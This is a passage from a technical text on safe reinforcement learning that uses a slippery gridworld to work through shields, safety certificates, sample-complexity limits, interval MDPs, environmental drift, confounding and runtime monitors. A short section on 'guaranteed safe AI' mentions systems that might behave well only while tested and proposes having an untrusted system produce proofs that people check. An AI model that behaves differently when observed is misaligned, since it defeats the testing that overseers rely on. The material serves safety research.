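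For the edge policy, we can assign a value of 0.06 to the start, the cell above it and the first slippery cell, 0.04 to the second slippery cell, 0.02 to the third, 0 to the cells after that and 1 to the cliff. From the first slippery cell, the expected next value is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.0592, which is below 0.06. The other cells pass the same check, so the edge policy falls off the cliff in at most 6% of attempts (the exact figure is 5.9%). Each check involves only one step, so we don't need to follow the policy over whole episodes. The risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues satisfy the same condition, but the agent chooses the values as it goes.

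A Lyapunov function proves that a system approaches a target. In a finite deterministic model, the function only needs to be 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Under the cautious policy, the number of moves left to the goal has these properties, which proves that the agent arrives. A barrier certificate can't prove this, since an agent that never moves is also safe.

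When the state is continuous, the conditions must hold at infinitely many points. Engineers search for a certificate among polynomials or train a neural network to produce one, then verify it with the tools they use for policies. The proof depends only on this check, not on how they found the certificate. A control barrier function works as a kind of shield by permitting only actions that keep the system on the safe side of the barrier. Banerjee and colleagues point out that such methods tend to assume smooth dynamics with known equations, which many reinforcement learning problems lack.

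### Computing time in place of samples

Synthesis on the grid required no episodes at all, whereas the theorems for R-MAX and SPIBB require millions of samples of a single action. Instead of data, the designer has to supply a list of which cells are slippery and where each move can lead, and a computer has to do the rest:

| Task | Size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Shield for the water tank | 602 game states | under 1 second |
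| Shield for the 15-by-9 grid | 135 cells and a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Shield for the 9-by-9 grid | 81 cells, four with bombs | 2 seconds |
| Search for a recoverable path | about 1,000 states | 0.4 seconds per step |
| Verification of the cart controller over 7 steps | 75,000 states | 30 minutes |
| Verification of the pivot controller over 7 steps | 225,000 states | 50 minutes |

The times come from different computers and programs, so they indicate only orders of magnitude. An agent that decides ten times a second could use any of the shields in the table, because they are computed in advance, but it couldn't wait 0.4 seconds for each recovery step. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to help.

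The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. Two robots on the 25-cell grid can be in 625 arrangements, and ten robots in about 10¹⁴. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute their shield while the agent is moving and consider only the states it might reach soon. For example, the computation can run while the agent travels down a corridor and has no decision to make. They give no limit on how long this can take. If the computation isn't finished when the agent reaches the end of the corridor, the agent has to wait, so the method suits only tasks in which waiting is safe.

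A good abstraction often saves more computation than a faster algorithm. The abstraction for the Seaquest shield could leave out almost everything on the screen, and leaving out the coins in Pacman avoided an astronomical increase in the number of states. But someone has to know that the omitted details don't affect safety, and calculations on the abstraction can't confirm this.

### A hole and a vase

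Suppose the middle cell of the third row is a hole, but the abstraction records it as ordinary floor. The slippery cells are still outside the winning region, so the agent takes the cautious route, and the shield permits every move, including the one into the hole.

The theorem still holds, because it covers only environments that match the abstraction. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the agent's player wins if an observation contradicts the abstraction, so a shield built from that game permits every action from then on. A designer can instead monitor the abstraction and stop the agent when an observation contradicts it, but that wouldn't prevent the fall in this case, because the fall is the first such observation.

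In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) handle obstacles missing from the model by treating everything the robot can't yet see as unsafe. At each step, their shield ensures that the robot can stay in the visible area indefinitely, and it enlarges that area when the robot sees enough to justify it. An agent on the grid that could see neighbouring cells would notice the hole before stepping into it and go around through the second row, where the best value is 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49. The guarantee depends on the sensors and applies only to obstacles that don't move.

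Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per obstacle in advance, because 20 possible obstacles form about a million combinations and computing a shield for each combination would take far too long. When the robot sees several obstacles, a program keeps only the actions that all of their shields permit. This can leave a state with no permitted action, for example when one shield permits only "left" and another only "right". The program therefore removes such states, along with any actions that might lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has a permitted action. The advance computation took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

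An error in the specification is harder to notice, because nothing the agent observes will contradict it. Suppose the abstraction is perfect, but a vase stands in the middle of the third row and the specification mentions only the cliff. Without a shield, an agent that maximises reward walks along the cliff edge and never touches the vase. The shield blocks that route, and the fastest remaining one goes through the vase. The proof is correct and the agent obeys its specification, but the agent hits a vase it would have avoided without the shield.

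### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to advanced AI, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". A system would need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would produce a checkable proof of safety relative to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability of harm under that model.

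One argument for verification is that a proof covers cases that tests are unlikely to reach, such as the inputs that made five apparently safe policies steer into walls. This matters more if a system might behave well only while people are testing it. A shield checks every action against the model, so it doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or what the agent is trying to do.

Finding a policy and a certificate proving that it meets the specification can be very hard, but checking the certificate is much easier. So a powerful, untrusted system could do the search, and people would need to trust only the checker, the model and the specification.

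Critics doubt that anyone can write the model. An abstraction must include everything the environment might do, but if it is too cautious, it leaves the agent with no action that counts as safe. If the designer of the grid didn't know which cells were slippery and marked them all as possibly slippery, every cell but the goal would drop out of the winning region in the first round. The start would drop out too, so no shield could exist. The effects of a medical recommendation or a piece of software on its users are far less certain than the effects of a move on the grid.

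Writing the specification is just as difficult. "Never enter these three cells" is easy to express in temporal logic, but nobody has a formula for deception or harm to a person's interests. An agent that searches for the highest reward among the permitted actions will tend to find harmful ones that the specification fails to rule out, as the agent with the vase does.

Verification doesn't yet work for large networks. Bacci and Parker's cart controller has about 8,800 parameters, and a language model with 8 billion has roughly 900,000 times as many. Corsi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it is not clear how to verify large language models. According to the 2025 paper on dynamic shields, most methods for verifying learned controllers either don't scale to large networks or can't handle rules that must hold forever.

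A shield works without inspecting the agent's network, so the network's size is not an obstacle. Objections about verification therefore apply to it less than objections about the model and the specification, which makes shields best suited to narrow uses. For example, a rule that an agent may send data only to a fixed list of addresses is easy to formalise, and a program can enforce it on a system of any size. But the rule limits only the harm that passes through that connection, and it does not restrict what the agent sends to the listed addresses.

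## When the model must be learned or is wrong

A shield for the grid requires a list of where each move can lead. Without that list, a program has to learn the transitions from samples, and for some specifications no number of samples fixed in advance gives a PAC guarantee. This is true even in a simulator, where the agent can fall any number of times.

### Transitions too rare to see

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves this with two environments. In the first, one action moves the agent to a goal with probability p and otherwise leaves it where it is, while the other action does the same with a trap instead of a goal. The second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. In either environment, an agent that keeps taking the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, however small p is, while one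 that keeps taking the wrong action ends up in the trap.

Until a learner sees the agent leave the starting state, its data look the same in both environments. After N samples, it has seen no exit with probability at least $(1-p)^N$. Any policy it then returns can be near-optimal in only one environment, so in at least one of them it fails with probability at least half of $(1-p)^N$. Keeping this at or below δ requires

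$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.05, the learner needs 230 samples if p is 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown, the learner cannot determine when it has enough samples.

The same two environments rule out a PAC guarantee for "never enter the trap". Yang and colleagues show that a formula in linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. For any other formula, some run loops forever, and a different ending would change whether the run satisfies the formula, no matter how many loops came first. The proof turns the loop into the waiting state and the different ending into a rare exit. In experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

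The bounds for R-MAX don't contain p because discounting makes very rare transitions unimportant. If the goal has value 10 and γ is 0.9, repeating the right action is worth more than 1 only when p exceeds about 0.012. Below that, both actions are within ε = 1 of optimal.

### Changing the objective

Discounting therefore restores the guarantee, but it can change which policy is best. On the grid, it favours the edge policy, although the cautious policy is more likely to reach the goal. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof that no translation of "eventually reach the goal" into discounted rewards preserves optimal or even near-optimal policies in general. A deadline also restores the guarantee, but it too can change which policy is best. If the agent must arrive within seven steps, the cautious route is too long.

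*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) uses a softer limit, the expected conditional distance, which is the expected number of steps a policy takes to reach the target, counting runs that never reach it as 0. This distance is 8 for the cautious policy and 6 × 0.98³ = 5.65 for the edge policy. The user chooses a limit ℓ, and the guarantee compares the learner only with policies within that limit. With ℓ = 6, the best permitted policy takes the edge on 85% of attempts and the cautious route on the rest, reaching the goal 95% of the time.

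The limit lets the learner abandon long runs, because a policy that satisfies it rarely reaches the target much later than step ℓ. The limit requires no assumption about the environment, but if ℓ is too small, the guarantee compares the learner with a poor policy.

Svoboda and colleagues also prove that the number of mistakes must grow with the expected conditional distance. In a ten-state chain where each step forward succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise sends the agent back to the start, this distance is at least a billion. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the number of samples is of order $S^6A\ell^3/\varepsilon^6$. On the grid with ℓ = 8 and a tolerance of 0.1 in the probability of reaching the goal, the bound is 5 × 10¹⁷ samples.

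### A known minimum probability

A designer may instead know that every possible transition has at least some probability $p_{\min}$. ASE, the algorithm that explores by analogy, relies on the same assumption. After n visits to a state-action pair, the chance of having missed a particular successor is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, solve for the number of visits:

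$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta_T}{\ln(1-p_{\min})},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the share of the failure probability allotted to each transition. With 100 state-action pairs and at most four successors each, there are 400 transitions, so a δ of 0.05 leaves $\delta_T$ = 0.000125.

| Minimum probability | Visits per pair | Time for all 100 pairs at one visit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.01 | about 900 | 25 hours |
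| 0.001 | about 9,000 | 10 days |
| 0.000001 | about 9 million | 28 years |

Covering a single transition of probability 0.01 would take about 300 visits, and covering all 400 would only triple that. The minimum probability matters far more, and the data can't confirm it. A learner that assumes a minimum of 0.01 stops after 900 visits, when it has less than a 0.1% chance of having seen a successor with probability one in a million.

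Palasamudram and colleagues avoid the assumption by guessing the minimum probability. In stage k, their algorithm assumes a minimum of 1/2ᵏ and sets its error tolerance and failure probability to the same number. On the grid, the true minimum is 0.02, and the best suboptimal policy reaches the goal with probability 0.98. From the sixth stage on, both the guess and the tolerance are below 0.02, so if every stage runs enough simulations, all later policies are optimal with probability at least 97%. The algorithm is certain to settle on optimal policies eventually, but someone who doesn't know the minimum probability can't tell when it has done so.

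### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses simulations to estimate how likely a system is to satisfy a specification. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues counts transitions and computes a lower limit for the probability of each one. These limits add up to less than 1, which leaves some probability unassigned. The algorithm assumes that all of this remainder leads to the goal when it computes an upper bound on the chance of reaching the goal, and that none of it does when it computes a lower bound. For example, suppose one of five samples of an action led to the goal and the other four led to a dead end. If each limit is allowed a 0.1 probability of being wrong, the lower limit for the dead end is 0.32, so the upper bound for reaching the goal is 0.68.

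Loops need separate treatment because ordinary updates may never lower their upper bounds. For example, an agent at the start of the grid can push left against the wall forever. The upper bound for pushing left is the upper bound for the start, so if both begin at 1, ordinary updates leave them there. The algorithm has to recognise such a region and replace its upper bound with that of the best action that leaves it. The new bound may be false if the algorithm has missed an exit, so it first samples the actions that seem to stay inside the region, as many times as the formula above requires.

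Ashok and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 problems with up to 83,000 states, allowing 30 minutes for each. Given only the minimum probability, it narrowed the answer to an interval less than 0.1 wide on six problems. When it was also given the number of successors for each action, it did so on 14 problems within six minutes. On a 272-state problem, an earlier algorithm with a PAC guarantee would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update.

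Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, reduce the number of samples further by working out which probabilities affect the answer. If we know where each move on the grid can lead, we know the cautious route is certain to reach the goal, so we don't need to estimate how slippery the other cells are. On nine test problems, this method and better confidence intervals together needed between half and less than a hundredth of the data for the same precision. The largest reduction was from 61,140 samples to 455.

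### Interval MDPs

A planner can also use the counts to choose a policy. An interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number, is one kind of robust MDP. In a robust MDP, the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of models. If the set contains the true model with probability at least 1−δ, then with at least that probability the policy does at least as well in the real environment as its worst-case value. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard construction, which computes a separate confidence interval for each transition and divides δ among them.

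Suppose each slippery move on the edge route was tried 1,000 times and led to 20 falls, and the other moves are known. If δ is still divided among 400 transitions, Hoeffding's inequality puts each slip probability below 0.090. The edge policy is then worth at least 4.01, so the planner chooses the cautious policy, which is worth 4.30. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution and puts each slip probability below 0.043. This raises the edge policy's guaranteed value to 4.66, so the planner chooses it instead. Hoeffding's inequality would need about nine times as many samples to give the same limit.

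The gain is this large because falls are rare. Meggendorfer and colleagues saved only 17% to 31% from better intervals alone, but they planned for the worst case, in which a transition happens half the time.

Interval MDPs are conservative because they allow every probability to take its worst value simultaneously. In this example, all three slip probabilities are at their upper limits, although errors in three independent estimates would usually partly cancel. The intervals also don't capture any connection between transitions. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. The chance of success at each position is a known combination of the two channels' reliabilities, so data from one position also restrict what is possible at the others. Using these relationships gave much tighter estimates in their experiments. But finding the best policy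 when probabilities are linked this way is NP-hard in general, so they enlarge the set of allowed probabilities to make the problem tractable, which loses some of the precision.

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses an interval MDP only to design a policy and then certifies that policy directly from the data. The intervals no longer need to contain the true model, so they can be narrower.

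Very small probabilities remain a problem for general temporal logic. If the interval for an exit runs from 0 to 0.001, the agent may be unable to leave a region or may be certain to leave it eventually. Schnitzer and colleagues note that existing methods therefore often assume the designer knows all possible successors. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, extend verification to all of linear temporal logic but find a sharp distinction that depends on the structure of the intervals.

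### When the environment drifts

A confidence interval describes the process that produced the data. Suppose the slip probability rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.1 while someone records 1,000 moves from the slippery cells. The average over the log is about 0.06, so a planner calculates a value of 4.41 for the edge policy and selects it over the cautious one. But at the current slip probability of 0.1, the edge policy is worth only 3.87. Recording more moves over the same period would narrow the interval around 0.06, even though the slip probability is now 0.1.

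This invalidates importance-sampling bounds, SPIBB's guarantee, the certified value from an interval MDP, and a probabilistic shield's limit on risk. The shield that blocks every route through the slippery cells still works, because it never used the slip probability.

The drift appears in this log as a rise in the average slip probability, from about 0.04 in the first half to 0.08 in the second. With about 430 moves in each half, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No test on the log can detect a change that happens after the log ends.

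One remedy is to widen the intervals to cover possible changes. A robust planner that allows slip probabilities up to 0.1 takes the cautious route. If the probability stays at 0.02, this choice lowers the value by 0.70. The certificate for any policy that uses those cells can still be false if the probability rises to 0.2.

The designer can instead assume a maximum rate of change and use only recent data. A longer window reduces random error but includes more outdated moves. If the slip probability changes by at most ρ per move, the estimate from the last n moves exceeds or falls short of the current value by at most about

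$$\frac{\rho n}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability 1−δ in either direction. With δ = 0.05 and the drift in this example, the best window is about 620 moves and the margin is 0.074. Older data can't reduce it any further. Even if the drift were half as fast, the margin would shrink by only about a fifth.

Yash Chandak and colleagues proposed a third approach in 2020. They use importance sampling to estimate how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode, then fit a trend to these estimates to forecast its future performance. The method replaces a policy only if the forecast is good enough. In simulations of product recommendations and diabetes treatment, a method that assumed a stationary environment became less reliable as changes got faster, while theirs was affected much less. Their method assumes that performance changes smoothly, so it offers no protection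 when a part of the robot suddenly breaks.

### A cause missing from the log

Confounding is harder to detect. Suppose the operator usually avoids the slippery cells on wet days but doesn't record the weather. Half of all days are wet, and the cells are harmless on dry days but cause a fall on 20% of moves on wet days. The operator takes the edge on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet days.

In the log, 4.9% of edge runs end in a fall, which suggests that the edge policy is worth 5.05. But an agent that takes the edge every day will fall in 24.4% of attempts, and its policy is worth 4.02, less than the cautious policy's 4.30.

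No amount of data logged this way can reveal the problem, because an ordinary grid whose three slippery cells have slip probabilities of 2.0%, 1.6% and 1.3% would produce logs with exactly the same distribution. On that grid, the edge policy really would be worth 5.05. Importance sampling, SPIBB and learned interval MDPs all give the same wrong answer, with statistical confidence that increases with more data. Running the edge policy on randomly chosen days gives the right answer, because the choice of route then does not depend on the weather.

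When a trial isn't possible, a sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion. In the marginal sensitivity model, the analyst assumes that hidden information changes the odds of each choice by at most a factor of Γ. The operator takes the edge on half of all days, so the odds in the log are even. If a run took place on a day when the odds of choosing the edge were only 1 to Γ, it should count for (1+Γ)/2 times as much. In the worst case, all the falls happened on such days, and the true risk is

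$$4.9\%\times\frac{1+\Gamma}{2}.$$

With Γ = 2, the risk is at most 7.3%. The edge remains the better choice until Γ reaches 6.8. In this example, the weather changes even odds to 9 to 1 in one direction or the other, so Γ is 9 and the formula gives the true risk of 24.4%. An analyst who assumed Γ = 2 would certify the wrong policy. The log contains no information about Γ, so the assumption has to come from someone who knows how the operator makes decisions.

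The bounds widen quickly if hidden information affects every step. With even odds and Γ = 1.2, one step can change a run's weight by a factor of 1.1, ten steps by 2.6 and 50 steps by 117. In 2020, Hongseok Namkoong and colleagues showed that even slight confounding at each step can badly bias an off-policy estimate. They developed tighter bounds for cases where confounding affects only one decision, such as a doctor's first choice of treatment. To use these bounds, the analyst must assume that the log records everything relevant to the later decisions.

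### A cost missing from the reward

Nobody had written down the harm to the vase on the shielded grid. Suppose that, instead of a vase, the three middle cells of the third row contain people working, and the agent disturbs them each time it takes the cautious route.

In this case, even running the policy gives no statistical evidence of a problem, because returns are exactly as predicted. The log may record every visit to those cells but not the harm the visits do. To discover the harm, someone has to notice the workers or receive a complaint.

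A robust planner can allow for uncertain rewards, just as it does for uncertain transitions. If each visit to an occupied cell lowers the reward by c, the cautious route has value 4.30 − 1.98c, while a longer route through the second row has value 3.49. A planner that allows for penalties from 0 to 0.5 takes the longer route because its worst-case value is higher. But the designer must already suspect that visits to these cells may carry a penalty. If the designer allows for a penalty in every cell, the planner may stay at the start.

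### Checking the model while the agent runs

A runtime monitor compares outcomes with the model's predictions and switches to a backup policy when they differ too much. The betting method used for confidence bounds also works here. On the grid, an imaginary gambler bets that the slip probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.1. Each fall multiplies the gambler's money by 0.1/0.02 = 5, and each safe move multiplies it by 0.9/0.98 = 0.92. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 times the original stake, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

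If the slip probability is 0.1 from the beginning, the alarm comes after about 43 slippery moves on average, or about 16 attempts along the edge, four of which end in a fall. A monitor that covers all 100 state-action pairs must divide the 5% among them, so it takes about 97 slippery moves and ten falls to detect the same change.

This monitor reacts slowly after a long uneventful period, because the gambler keeps losing money while the model is correct. If the change comes after 1,000 slippery moves, the alarm takes another 650 moves and 65 falls. The usual fix is to restore the gambler's original stake whenever the money drops below it. This makes false alarms inevitable in the long run, but the designer chooses how often to accept them. With a limit of one per 10,000 moves on average, the monitor detects the change within about 116 moves, or 12 falls, on average.

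The same kind of monitor would detect the hidden weather after about 16 edge runs, but it would never detect the disturbed workers without a sensor for complaints.

A monitor can still work when the model is no longer correct, but only if the system can survive the first few failures and the backup policy is safe in the changed environment. If one fall would destroy a robot, for example, counting falls is useless. The monitor would have to measure something that changes before a fall, such as how wet the floor is, and the designer would have to know that wet floors cause falls.
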